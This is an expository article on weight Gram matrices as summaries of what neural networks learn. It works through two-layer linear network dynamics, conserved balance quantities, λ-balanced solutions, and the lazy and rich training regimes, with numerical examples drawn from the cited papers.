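# Weight Gram matrices as measures of what a neural network has learned

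## Weight Gram matrices, representations and features

A weight Gram matrix is the product of one of a neural network's weight matrices and its transpose. A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers, by a matrix of weights. In most networks, it then applies a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation function, to each entry of the result before passing it to the next layer. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them by gradient descent, which takes many small steps, each in the direction that most quickly lowers the loss, a measure of the network's error on its training data.

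Training produces a network that does its task, together with thousands or billions of weights that nobody labelled. A single weight means little on its own, so researchers look for meaningful summaries of the weights. Weight Gram matrices are among the simplest candidates. Their formula contains no data, yet some researchers expect a great deal of them. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, call a layer's Gram matrix its "Neural Feature Matrix". Cha, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Gram Matrix Captures Sequential Feature Linearization in Deep Networks*, call it "the key object capturing feature dynamics".

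### Two products of one matrix

We can write a layer as z = W h, where the vector h holds its n inputs, the vector z holds its m outputs, and W is a matrix with m rows and n columns. A Gram matrix is a table of the inner products among a set of vectors. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is positive when the vectors point in broadly the same direction and zero when they are perpendicular.

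Column j of a weight matrix W holds the weights leaving input j, which give the direction z moves when input j increases. Row i holds the weights entering output i, which give the pattern of inputs that output responds to. The input-side Gram matrix, W^T W, is n × n, and its entry (i, j) is the inner product of columns i and j of W. The output-side Gram matrix, W W^T, is m × m, and its entry (i, j) is the inner product of rows i and j.

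A small example shows how different the two can look. The last three rows of the table repeat the calculation after rotating the layer's outputs by a quarter turn, R.

| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| W | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| W^T W | 5, 3 | 3, 5 |
| W W^T | 8, 0 | 0, 2 |
| R W | 1, −1 | 2, 2 |
| (R W)^T (R W) | 5, 3 | 3, 5 |
| (R W) (R W)^T | 2, 0 | 0, 8 |

The 3s appear because the two inputs of W move z in overlapping directions, and the 0s appear because the two outputs respond to perpendicular patterns of input.

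Yet both matrices have the eigenvalues 8 and 2. (An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix only stretches, and the eigenvalue is the stretch factor.) The two Gram matrices of any W have the same nonzero eigenvalues. Suppose W^T W v = s v with s not zero. Multiplying both sides by W gives W W^T (W v) = s (W v), so W v is an eigenvector of the output-side matrix with the same eigenvalue s. In the example, v = (1, 1) has eigenvalue 8 on the input side, and W v = (4, 0) has eigenvalue 8 on the output side. When the two matrices differ in size, the larger one's extra eigenvalues are all zero. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network with 64 units in each hidden layer to detect rosy cheeks in colour photographs of faces. The first layer's input-side Gram matrix has 27,648 rows, one for each colour value of each pixel, but at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues.

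The quarter turn leaves W^T W unchanged. For any rotation or reflection R, (R W)^T (R W) = W^T R^T R W = W^T W, because R^T R is the identity. Conversely, W^T W determines W up to a rotation or reflection of the layer's outputs, because its entries are the inner products of W's columns, which fix the columns' lengths and the angles between them. Radhakrishnan and colleagues observe that the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of W^T W recover how W scales and rotates the layer's inputs, which is right except for this final rotation or reflection. It makes no difference if everything after the layer is linear and can absorb it, but it matters once an activation function acts on each output separately.

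### Which input, which output

The words "input" and "output" mean two different things in this literature. *The Reference Matters* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) predicts facts about a model, such as which classes of data it was trained on, from the weights of a single layer. It uses both Gram matrices of that layer, relating W^T W to the features entering the layer and W W^T to the features leaving it. MVProbe, an earlier method of the same kind, has "column" and "row" versions of the same two products.

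Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, work instead with a two-layer linear network, that is, a network without activation functions, whose prediction for an input x is W2 W1 x. They follow W1^T W1, which faces the data, and W2 W2^T, which faces the predictions. These come from different layers, and they need not share any eigenvalues. A two-layer network has four Gram matrices in all:

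| Product | What it compares | Name |
|---|---|---|
| W1^T W1 | weights leaving each network input | network input Gram (input side of layer 1) |
| W1 W1^T | weights entering each hidden unit | output-side Gram matrix of layer 1 |
| W2^T W2 | weights leaving each hidden unit | input-side Gram matrix of layer 2 |
| W2 W2^T | weights entering each network output | network output Gram (output side of layer 2) |

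"Input-side" and "output-side" refer to one layer, while "network input" and "network output" refer to the two ends of the network. The two middle products both have one row per hidden unit, so they can be subtracted from each other. The two end products usually can't, because their sizes usually differ. Dominé and colleagues place the end products on the diagonal of one large matrix whose off-diagonal blocks are W2 W1, the function the network computes, and its transpose. This lets them study the function and the two Gram matrices together.

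### Representations

A network's representation is the set of hidden activations it produces on a set of inputs. For a linear first layer, the hidden activations on input x are h = W1 x. If the columns of X are the inputs, the columns of H = W1 X are their hidden activations.

Individual entries of H are hard to compare between networks, since two networks can represent the same information with activations that differ by a rotation. Researchers therefore often compare the representational similarity matrix (RSM), the table of inner products between the hidden activations for every pair of inputs, which doesn't change when all the activations are rotated together. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, trained pairs of linear networks on the same task from different small random weights. The hidden units of the two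 networks responded quite differently, but their RSMs were nearly identical. When the initial random weights were large, the RSMs differed too.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, write the RSM of a linear first layer in a form that brings in the Gram matrix. The derivation takes one line:

RSM = H^T H = (W1 X)^T (W1 X) = X^T W1^T W1 X.

The weights form the middle of this product, between two factors of the data matrix X. If X is the identity matrix, the RSM equals W1^T W1. This happens when the inputs are one-hot, meaning that each item has its own coordinate, set to 1 for that item and 0 for all others. Saxe and colleagues use a toy world of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. If each has a one-hot code, the canary–salmon entry of W1^T W1 equals the similarity of the network's hidden activations for canary and salmon.

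The RSM and the Gram matrix agree for all weights only if X is the identity or its negative. For example, if W1 is the matrix W from the first table and the inputs are (1, 1) and (1, −1), the hidden activations are (4, 0) and (0, −2). The RSM then has 16 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the Gram matrix has 5s on its diagonal and 3s elsewhere. The hidden representations are perpendicular even though the weights leaving the two input coordinates overlap. Because the inputs, like one-hot vectors, are perpendicular and equal in length, the eigenvalues of the two matrices agree up to a factor of two, but the matrices themselves still differ. Braun and colleagues encode the items of a similar task as random vectors, so the item similarities can't be read off the entries of W1^T W1 without X.

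A similar matrix can be built for the output end of the network. Let Y hold the target outputs. If W2 can produce Y, the smallest hidden activations that it maps to Y are W2^+ Y, where ^+ marks the pseudoinverse, which replaces the inverse for matrices that may not have one. The inner products of these activations form the matrix Y^T (W2 W2^T)^+ Y, which Dominé and colleagues use as an RSM for the output end. Here too, the Gram matrix must be multiplied by data on both sides to describe similarities between examples.

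### Features

"Feature" is a looser word. Broadly, it means a property or direction of the input that the network uses for its task. Radhakrishnan and colleagues use it for "patterns in data", such as the pixels around the eyes in a photograph, but also for the activations that enter a layer. Cha and colleagues use it mostly for activations. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a network's internal parts do, tend to use it more narrowly. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues treat features as properties of the input that a network represents as directions in its activation space. They show that a small network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which they call superposition.

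*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) gives the formula for a toy model as ReLU(W^T W x + b), which contains the Gram matrix W^T W. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a vector of constants. Each entry of x is one feature, and the matching column of W is that feature's direction in the hidden layer. The model has to reproduce x using a hidden layer with fewer dimensions than there are features. Each diagonal entry of W^T W is how strongly a feature is reproduced, and each off-diagonal entry is the interference between two features.

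With five features and two hidden dimensions, the columns of W can settle into a regular pentagon. If they have length 1, the entries of W^T W are about 0.31 for neighbouring features and −0.81 for non-neighbouring ones, which reveals the pentagon. The output-side matrix W W^T is 2.5 times the identity. Two features at right angles plus three spaced at 120 degrees would give the same matrix, so W W^T cannot distinguish these two arrangements. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) analyses such geometries using the "frame operator", which in standard usage is this output-side product. Its theorems concern how features spread over the operator's eigenspaces, and recovering the shape inside each eigenspace requires further classification.

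### The neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) compares two inputs, x and x', by taking the gradient of the network's output with respect to all the weights at each input and forming the inner product of the two gradients. If it is large, a training step that corrects the prediction at x will also move the prediction at x'. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that this kernel governs how the network's function changes under gradient descent. The kernel changes during training in a network of finite width, but as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, it approaches a limit that stays constant during training.

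In a two-layer linear network, the kernel can be computed by hand. The gradient of output k with respect to W2 has the hidden activations h(x) in row k and zeros elsewhere. For outputs k and k', these gradients therefore contribute h(x)·h(x'), an entry of the RSM, when k = k' and zero otherwise. The gradient of output k with respect to W1 combines row k of W2 with the input x, and contributes entry (k, k') of W2 W2^T times x·x'. Dominé and colleagues write the sum of the two parts for a whole dataset, and it depends only on the network input Gram, the network output Gram and the data. The kernel therefore stays constant during training if both Gram matrices do.

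### Lazy and rich training

In the lazy regime, a network's internal representations stay close to their initial state while its error falls. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) call training lazy if the network's path stays close, throughout training, to the path its linear approximation around the starting weights would take. The NTK then stays nearly fixed. The paper also shows that training can be lazy without great width. Multiplying the model's output by a large factor is enough, provided that the output starts near zero, and larger starting weights can have the same effect. Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, performed worse when pushed into the lazy regime, so lazy training is unlikely to be the reason for deep learning's success on hard tasks.

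In the rich regime the representations change to fit the task, and the NTK changes with them. In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) studied the transition between the regimes in a simple linear model with more parameters than training examples, where many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. From large starting weights, gradient descent finds the fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. From very small ones, it finds the fit with the smallest sum of absolute values, which favours solutions with few non-zero coefficients. If only r of d inputs matter, gradient descent needs on the order of r log d examples to generalise well from the small starting weights, compared with on the order of d from the large ones.

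Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained two networks to detect glasses in photographs of faces, one with its first layer frozen at the starting weights and one with every layer free to change. Both fitted the training set, but the fully trained network made far fewer errors on new photographs. The diagonal of its first layer's W^T W had come to show the outline of a pair of glasses, while W^T W in the frozen layer stayed the same. The later layers of the network with the frozen first layer could still learn, however, so a constant Gram matrix in one layer does not show that a network has learned nothing.

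### The question of what weights reveal

The same weights can give different similarities on different data, since RSM = X^T W1^T W1 X. Braun and colleagues also show that a two-layer linear network can change its W1^T W1 while computing exactly the same function. Both results call for caution about Shin and colleagues' claim that the change in a Gram matrix during training "encodes learned features", even though the outline of the glasses makes it easy to accept. The question is therefore when a quantity computed from weights alone can show what a network has learned, and what else we must know about the data, the starting weights and the way training went.

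## How the two Gram matrices evolve in a two-layer linear network

We can calculate the Gram matrices of a two-layer linear network at every moment of training from the starting weights and the data, which makes the network useful for studying when these matrices show what a network has learned. The network computes only linear functions of its input, but its training is nonlinear because the two layers' weight matrices are multiplied together. Saxe and colleagues found that its hidden representations pass through much the same stages as those in an earlier simulation of a nonlinear network.

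### Gradient flow

The network predicts W2 W1 x for an input x with target y. Let M = W2 W1 be the matrix of the function it computes, and let Σ be the average of y x^T over the training examples, which measures how strongly each target coordinate is associated with each input coordinate. Assume the inputs are whitened, meaning that the average of x x^T is the identity matrix, so the input coordinates are uncorrelated and equally strong. The loss is half the average squared distance between predictions and targets. This equals half the sum of the squared entries of the remaining error E = Σ − M, plus a constant, so training moves M towards Σ.

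Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent with ever smaller steps, in which the weights change continuously:

dW1/dt = W2^T E

dW2/dt = E W1^T

One unit of time corresponds to 1/η steps of gradient descent with learning rate η, for instance 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. The product rule now gives the change in W1^T W1, the network input Gram, as (dW1/dt)^T W1 + W1^T (dW1/dt). Substituting the first equation, and doing the same for W2 W2^T, the network output Gram, gives

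d(W1^T W1)/dt = E^T M + M^T E

d(W2 W2^T)/dt = E M^T + M E^T

The right-hand sides contain only the function and the remaining error. Both Gram matrices therefore stop changing once the error reaches zero. If two networks pass through the same functions at the same times, their Gram matrices change by the same amounts, so any difference between them stays constant throughout training.

The path that the function takes depends in turn on the Gram matrices:

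dM/dt = E W1^T W1 + W2 W2^T E

The network corrects its errors quickly where the Gram matrices are large. These three equations form a closed system in which the individual weights no longer appear.

### A quantity that training conserves

The two products with one row per hidden unit change as follows:

d(W2^T W2)/dt = W1 E^T W2 + W2^T E W1^T

d(W1 W1^T)/dt = W2^T E W1^T + W1 E^T W2

The right-hand sides contain the same two terms, so the difference W2^T W2 − W1 W1^T stays constant during training. Each diagonal entry of this difference is the squared length of one hidden unit's outgoing weights minus the squared length of its incoming weights, so training can lengthen one set only if it also lengthens the other.

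The proof does not use the formula for E. For any other differentiable loss on the network's predictions, we can replace E with the negative gradient of the loss with respect to M, and the same terms cancel. They also cancel when the inputs are correlated. The cancellation is exact only in continuous time, because a single step of size η changes the difference by η² (W1 E^T E W1^T − W2^T E E^T W2), which is small for small learning rates but not zero.

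A network is zero-balanced if W2^T W2 = W1 W1^T. Random starting weights almost never satisfy this exactly, but if they are small, the difference between the two matrices is on the order of the square of the starting weights and stays that small while the weights grow. A network that starts with large random weights keeps a large difference, however long it trains. Dominé and colleagues solve the case in which the difference is a multiple λ of the identity, and most of what follows concerns λ = 0.

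### The function and both Gram matrices in one matrix

Let Q be the matrix with W1^T on top of W2. It has one row for each network input and each network output, and one column for each hidden unit. Its product with its own transpose has four blocks:

| QQ^T | Network inputs | Network outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Network inputs | W1^T W1 | (W2 W1)^T |
| Network outputs | W2 W1 | W2 W2^T |

QQ^T is the Gram matrix of the rows of Q. An input's row holds the weights leaving that input, and an output's row holds the weights entering that output. Both rows have one entry per hidden unit, so we can take their inner product. It equals the entry for that input and output in the matrix of the network's linear function.

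Braun, Dominé and colleagues, in *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge* (2022), start from a result that they credit to Kenji Fukumizu (1998). For a zero-balanced network with whitened inputs, QQ^T obeys

d(QQ^T)/dt = F QQ^T + QQ^T F − (QQ^T)²

where F has Σ in its lower left block, Σ^T in its upper right block and zeros elsewhere. We can check this for the upper left block. Substituting E = Σ − M into the earlier equation for W1^T W1 gives Σ^T M + M^T Σ − 2 M^T M. The new equation gives Σ^T M + M^T Σ − M^T M − (W1^T W1)². The two agree if M^T M = (W1^T W1)². Since M^T M = W1^T (W2^T W2) W1, we only have to replace W2^T W2 with W1 W1^T, which is what zero balance allows.

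This is a matrix Riccati equation, a type of equation in which the rate of change is quadratic in the unknown. Such equations are solvable because the inverse of the unknown obeys a linear equation. In the version for single numbers, if dq/dt = 2fq − q², then p = 1/q satisfies dp/dt = 1 − 2fp. The matrix version has the solution

QQ^T(t) = e^(Ft) Q(0) [I + Q(0)^T K(t) Q(0)]^(−1) Q(0)^T e^(Ft)

where K(t) is the integral of e^(2Fr) over r from 0 to t.

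To interpret the formula, we use the singular value decomposition to write Σ as a sum of terms s u v^T. Each term, or mode, links an input direction v to an output direction u with strength s. The input directions are orthonormal, and so are the output directions. Each mode gives F two eigenvectors, v stacked on u with eigenvalue s and v stacked on −u with eigenvalue −s. The factor e^(Ft) therefore amplifies the part of the starting weights in which v and u share a pattern of hidden units, and shrinks the part in which their patterns are opposite. The expression in brackets stops the growth at the strength the task requires.

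The solution gives the function, the loss, both Gram matrices and the neural tangent kernel at any time, without running the training. It gives the weights only up to a rotation of the hidden units, which leaves QQ^T unchanged. Braun, Dominé and colleagues rewrote the solution using only decaying exponentials, which keeps it accurate over long training times, and extended it to networks with unequal numbers of inputs and outputs. They compared the formula with gradient descent in 50 networks of random size on random data, using learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.05, and the gap shrank as the learning rate decreased.

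They also proved where training ends. If U and V hold the output and input directions of the modes and S holds the strengths on its diagonal, then

W2 W1 → U S V^T, W1^T W1 → V S V^T, W2 W2^T → U S U^T.

The network input Gram ends up with the task's input directions as eigenvectors and the task's strengths as eigenvalues, and the network output Gram ends up with the output directions and the same strengths. This is the best case for reading a network through its weights, because the two Gram matrices show the strength of every mode and the lines along which its input and output directions lie. But they don't show a mode's sign. Replacing u with −u reverses the sign of s u v^T but leaves U S U^T unchanged, so a network that has learned Σ and one that has learned −Σ have the same final Gram matrices. If two modes are equally strong, the Gram matrices also don't show which output direction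 belongs to which input direction.

The Gram matrices also describe only the latest task, because none of the three limits depends on the starting weights. If the network learns task A and then task B to convergence, its Gram matrices are the same as if it had learned only B. The loss on A is then half the sum of the squared entries of Σ_A − Σ_B, plus a constant.

### Two strengths and two learning times

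The simplest case is a zero-balanced network whose starting weights already line up with the modes. Each mode then evolves separately. For a single mode we can treat the two layers as single weights w1 and w2, both equal to √s, where s is the strength that the network has reached so far. If s* is the strength in the task, then dw1/dt = w2 (s* − s) and dw2/dt = w1 (s* − s), so

ds/dt = w2² (s* − s) + w1² (s* − s) = 2s(s* − s).

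The factor s makes learning slow at first, because the error reaches each weight multiplied by the other, and both are small. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

s(t) = s* / (1 + (s*/s(0) − 1) e^(−2s*t))

A mode's strength s(t) reaches half of s* at time ln(s*/s(0) − 1) / (2s*). If s(0) = 0.01, this takes about 0.95 units of time for a mode with s* = 3 and about 2.3 for a mode with s* = 1.

A task with two items shows how this affects the Gram matrix. Let Σ have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), so that each item has mostly its own property and partly the other's. The shared mode, along (1, 1), has strength 3, and the difference mode, along (1, −1), has strength 1. Let W1 and W2 both start as 0.1 times the identity. Because Σ is symmetric and has positive eigenvalues, W1^T W1, W2 W2^T and W2 W1 are the same matrix throughout training. The last column gives the cosine of the angle between the two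 items' hidden activations, which is the off-diagonal entry divided by the diagonal one.

| Time | Shared mode | Difference mode | Diagonal entries | Off-diagonal entries | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1.72 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 2.89 | 0.17 | 1.53 | 1.36 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 2.99 | 0.36 | 1.67 | 1.32 | 0.79 |
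| 3 | 3.00 | 0.80 | 1.90 | 1.10 | 0.58 |
| Limit | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

At time 1 the network represents the two items almost identically, because it has learned what they share but hardly anything about how they differ. Anyone who used the Gram matrix from that moment to describe the task would greatly overestimate how similar the items are.

With smaller starting weights, each mode begins to rise later but takes just as long to do so. A mode always takes ln(81) / (2s*) to rise from a tenth to nine tenths of its final strength, which is 0.73 for the strong mode and 2.2 for the weak one. If both start at 0.000001, the half-way times move to about 2.5 and 6.9, and learning looks much more like a series of separate steps.

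A balanced network fails to learn the task if w1 and w2 start with equal size but opposite signs, so that s is negative, and the task requires a positive s*. Both weights shrink towards zero, and s approaches zero without crossing it. Braun, Dominé and colleagues call this reversal learning. It happens if, after training, someone swaps the labels of two neighbouring items. In their simulations, numerical noise eventually pushed the weights off this path, but only after a long delay.

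Real starting weights don't line up with the task. The same paper treats this case for equal numbers of inputs and outputs, still with balanced weights and with the further condition that both Gram matrices start out the same when written in the task's own directions. Let G = V^T W1^T W1 V be the network input Gram in those directions. Then

G(t) = [e^(−St) G(0)^(−1) e^(−St) + (I − e^(−2St)) S^(−1)]^(−1).

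The off-diagonal entries of G are unwanted couplings between modes, and they must vanish by the end of training. In the paper's two-mode networks, these entries stayed near zero with small starting weights, rose to a peak before vanishing with intermediate ones, and showed no peak with large ones.

With mode strengths of 3 and 1, and a G(0) that has 0.01 on its diagonal and 0.005 off it, the coupling between the modes peaks at about 0.11. Making G(0) a thousand times smaller lowers the peak only about tenfold, to 0.012. The equations for separate modes are therefore a good approximation when the starting weights are small, but the approximation improves slowly as the weights shrink.

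### Stage-like semantic learning

Saxe and colleagues used these separate modes to explain how children acquire concepts. Children tend to learn broad distinctions, such as animal or plant, before narrow ones, and long periods of little change can end in abrupt reorganisation. In the model, each input is an item, each output is a property such as "can fly", and the network starts from small random weights.

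The four items from earlier, a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, have four modes. The first is the same for all items, the second separates animals from plants, the third separates the canary from the salmon, and the fourth separates the oak from the rose. Let a1, a2 and a3 be the strengths the network has reached on the first three modes. If the data treat animals and plants symmetrically, then up to a common scale, the canary–salmon entry of W1^T W1 is a1/4 + a2/4 − a3/2, and the canary–oak entry is a1/4 − a2/4.

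The stages follow from these two expressions. When the network has learned only the first mode, all items look alike. As a2 grows, the canary moves closer to the salmon and away from the oak. Finally, a3 grows and separates the canary from the salmon.

To show that this order holds beyond one toy dataset, the paper generates data from a tree whose tips are the items. Each property starts with a value at the root and has a small chance of changing along each branch. The modes of such data follow the branches of the tree, and broader distinctions have greater strengths. Starting from a small strength ε, a mode comes within ε of its final strength s* in a time of about (1/s*) ln(s*/ε), so the network learns broad distinctions first. These stages come from having two layers. A network with a single weight matrix learns the same function without them, because each of its modes approaches its final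 strength exponentially, at a rate that doesn't depend on that strength.

The model also accounts for some false beliefs. Children sometimes claim things nobody could have taught them, such as that worms have bones. Similarly, the network predicts for a while that salmon can fly. The first two modes raise this prediction because the salmon shares them with the canary, and the third mode later lowers it. The off-diagonal entry in the two-item table also rises and falls, peaking at about 1.37 before settling at 1. The paper proves that a network with a single weight matrix never makes this kind of error.

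There may be an even earlier stage, in which the network ignores its input and its responses match the overall frequencies of the target labels. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) found this stage in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, where they added bias terms (constants that a layer adds to its outputs) to a linear network and solved it on a hierarchical category task.

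The match with child development is qualitative. The theory predicts an order and a shape of learning, and other theories could predict the same order. The result for the Gram matrices is firmer because it is a calculation. During training, a network's Gram matrix reflects the strongest part of the task first and the rest only later.

### Fast learning and structured Gram matrices

Braun, Dominé and colleagues used a similar semantic task to test whether slow, step-like learning is necessary for Gram matrices that show the task. Their task has eight living things, each with eight properties, arranged in a three-level tree. They trained the same network from three kinds of starting weights:

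| Starting weights | Learning curve | Gram matrices after training |
|---|---|---|
| Small and random | Slow, in steps | Match V S V^T and U S U^T |
| Large and random | Fast, exponential | Do not match |
| Large and zero-balanced | Fast, exponential | Match V S V^T and U S U^T |

All three networks end with the same function, but the one with the large random start does not end with both V S V^T and U S U^T as its Gram matrices. These two matrices can occur together only in a balanced network, and the conservation law keeps this network's large imbalance fixed throughout training. The network with the small random start is also imbalanced, but negligibly.

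The third row shows that fast exponential learning can occur outside the lazy regime, although researchers often treat it as a sign of that regime. We can't tell from the learning curve alone, or from the final function, whether the Gram matrices will reflect the task. In this setting, we have to know whether the starting weights were balanced.

### Similarity at the two ends

Braun, Dominé and colleagues write the similarity matrices for the two ends of the network as

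RSM_I = X^T W1^T W1 X

RSM_O = Y^T (W2 W2^T)^+ Y

RSM_I compares the actual hidden activations, H = W1 X, while RSM_O compares the smallest ones from which W2 could produce the targets Y.

Working backwards from the targets through W2 requires inverting W2 W2^T, which often has no inverse. It can't have one if there are more outputs than hidden units, because its rank is at most the number of hidden units. It also has no inverse if two properties always occur together and the network has learned identical weights for both. The pseudoinverse avoids the problem by inverting W2 W2^T only along eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues.

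If the network fits its targets exactly, so that Y = W2 H, then RSM_O = H^T P H, where P = W2^+ W2 removes the part of the hidden activations that doesn't affect the output. RSM_O therefore equals the hidden similarity matrix H^T H if and only if P removes nothing. Zero balance, W1 W1^T = W2^T W2, guarantees this because the hidden directions that W1 can produce are then exactly those that affect the output.

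Without balance, RSM_I and RSM_O can differ even at zero error. For example, a network might have one input, equal to 1, and two hidden units with activations of 1 and 2, where only the first unit has an outgoing weight, also equal to 1. The output is then 1. RSM_I is 5 and RSM_O is 1 because the second unit is active but doesn't affect the output.

Before the network fits its targets, the two matrices can differ greatly. In the two-item example with whitened inputs, the diagonal entries of RSM_I start at 0.02 and those of RSM_O at 1,000, and both end at 4. RSM_O starts so high because the output weights are tiny, so the hidden activations would have to be enormous to produce the targets. During training, RSM_O therefore describes the activations the network would need, and only RSM_I describes its actual representation.

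### What each assumption buys

| Assumption | What it buys | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Whitened inputs | The quadratic terms combine into (QQ^T)² | The three equations for M and the Gram matrices still form a closed system, but not this Riccati equation |
| Zero-balanced start | W1 W1^T can replace W2^T W2, and the task alone fixes the final Gram matrices | The final Gram matrices also depend on the starting weights |
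| Enough hidden units | Room for every mode of the task | The network can't learn the whole task |
| Squared loss | The error is simply Σ − M, so Σ is all we need to know about the task | The conservation law survives, but the closed solution doesn't |
| Gradient flow | Exact conservation and equations that calculus can solve | The balance drifts slightly with every step |

Dominé and colleagues acknowledge that whitening is a strong assumption and that relaxing it rules out an exact description in general. One special case remains manageable, in which the input directions v of the task are also eigenvectors of the average of x x^T. A mode with eigenvalue δ then follows ds/dt = 2s(s* − δs). Its final strength becomes s*/δ, while its early growth rate stays at 2s*. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* uses a model of this kind and notes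 that the input correlations change each mode's final strength but not how fast the network learns it.

According to the same paper, a network with fewer hidden units than modes learns only as many modes as it has hidden units, starting with the strongest. Its Gram matrices then describe a simplified version of the task. Even with a wide hidden layer, a mode that starts at exactly zero stays there, because ds/dt = 2s(s* − s) is zero when s = 0. Braun, Dominé and colleagues therefore also require the starting function to have full rank.

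All of this also assumes that the network is linear. The same researchers trained networks with two common nonlinear activation functions, tanh and ReLU, on sequences of tasks. The weights quickly became unbalanced, and the linear theory's predictions of how much the networks would forget were wrong.

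## How the initial balance between layers decides which Gram matrix shows the task

The exact solution in the previous section required a zero-balanced start. Dominé and colleagues relax this condition to W2^T W2 − W1 W1^T = λI, where λ can be any number and I is the identity. They call such networks λ-balanced. If λ is positive, the second layer has the larger weights, and if λ is negative, the first layer does. Training doesn't change λ. The solution for QQ^T still holds if we put −λ/2 and λ/2 on the diagonals of the two zero blocks of F.

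### The final eigenvalues

Adding a multiple of the identity to a matrix doesn't change its eigenvectors, so W1 W1^T and W2^T W2 share theirs. Each mode of the network's function therefore runs through a single direction in the hidden layer. Take a mode of strength s, and let p be its eigenvalue in W1^T W1 and q its eigenvalue in W2 W2^T. The balance condition gives q − p = λ. The layers stretch the mode by √p and √q, and the product of these factors is s, so pq = s². Solving the two equations gives

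p = √(s² + λ²/4) − λ/2

q = √(s² + λ²/4) + λ/2

Dominé and colleagues prove this for every moment of training, with s as the strength reached so far. (Their formula for the sizes of the weights, in a passage on noise, has the two signs the other way round, which contradicts the theorem.) At the end of training, s is the mode's strength in the task. For a task with strengths 3 and 1, and equal numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs, the final eigenvalues are:

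| λ | W1^T W1 | Ratio | W2 W2^T | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 10.83, 10.10 | 1.07 | 0.83, 0.10 | 8.4 |
| −2 | 4.16, 2.41 | 1.7 | 2.16, 0.41 | 5.2 |
| 0 | 3, 1 | 3 | 3, 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.16, 0.41 | 5.2 | 4.16, 2.41 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.83, 0.10 | 8.4 | 10.83, 10.10 | 1.07 |

All five networks compute the same function. At λ = 10 the network output Gram is almost a multiple of the identity, so anyone who looked only at this matrix would think the network had learned almost nothing about the task. The network input Gram is small, but it exaggerates the task's structure. When λ is large, p is close to s²/λ, so the ratio between its two eigenvalues approaches 9, although one mode is only 3 times as strong as the other.

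In principle, if we know λ, we can still recover the task from the flat matrix W2 W2^T by subtracting λI, which gives back the eigenvalues 0.83 and 0.10. In the two-item example from the previous section, the output Gram at λ = 10 has 10.47 on the diagonal and 0.37 off the diagonal. The input Gram has the same off-diagonal entry. But real starting weights satisfy the balance condition only roughly, and random deviations can easily be larger than 0.37.

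### Simulations, and large random weights

Dominé and colleagues trained networks with λ = −2, 0 and 2 on a tree-structured task about living things. The simulated loss, function, Gram matrices and NTK all matched the formulas. At λ = 0, the Gram matrices of both layers showed the task's hierarchy. As λ moves away from zero in either direction, the Gram matrix of the larger layer approaches a multiple of the identity, while the other layer's Gram matrix keeps the hierarchy but shrinks in proportion to 1/|λ|.

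The learning curves change as well. For a single mode with final strength s*,

ds/dt = (p + q)(s* − s) = √(4s² + λ²) (s* − s).

At λ = 0, this is the equation behind the S-shaped curves. When λ is large, the square root is close to |λ|, and every mode learns exponentially at the same rate. With λ = 10 and a start at s = 0, the modes of strength 3 and 1 both reach half their final strength at about time 0.07, compared with 0.95 and 2.3 in the balanced example. The rate is also nonzero at s = 0, so reversal learning succeeds, whereas it stalls in a zero-balanced network.

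When Dominé and colleagues started from large random weights, the NTK stayed fixed, as it does for large λ, but neither end of the trained network showed the hierarchy. Nakamuta and Teramae (2026), in *Learning Reshapes Power-Law Anisotropy in Internal Representations*, derive equations that explain why. The equations describe how the Gram matrices of both layers change during training in a linear network with random starting weights and a hidden layer much wider than its input and output. For each mode, training conserves q − p and (p + q)² − 4s², and therefore also pq − s².

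In a λ-balanced network, pq − s² is zero. With independent random weights, the two layers use unrelated patterns of hidden units, so s starts near zero even if p and q are large, and pq − s² stays large throughout training. Suppose both Gram matrices start as 10 times the identity. Then p and q remain equal, and both end at √(s² + 100), which is 10.44 for the mode of strength 3 and 10.05 for the mode of strength 1. Both matrices are therefore nearly the same for the two modes. The network isn't zero-balanced even though its layers stay equal in size, because balance also requires them to use the same hidden directions.

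Dominé and colleagues argue that common random initialisations come close to λ-balance in large networks, which bears on how far the λ-balanced theory applies in practice. LeCun initialisation, for example, gives each weight a variance of one over the number of inputs to its layer. The average of W2^T W2 − W1 W1^T is then a multiple of the identity, and the random spread of each entry shrinks as all the layers grow in proportion.

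The argument is weaker than it looks, because the number of entries also grows. If all three layers have n units, the difference between the two Gram matrices averages zero, and its entries shrink like 1/√n. But its eigenvalues have a root mean square of about √2 for any large n, while the eigenvalues of each Gram matrix average 1. The mismatch along the eigenvectors of the difference is therefore as large as the Gram matrices themselves, even when every entry is small.

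### A static kernel with learned structure

Dominé and colleagues call the regime at large positive or negative λ "semi-structured lazy". The NTK hardly changes during training, so the network is lazy by the usual test, but the smaller layer still learns the task.

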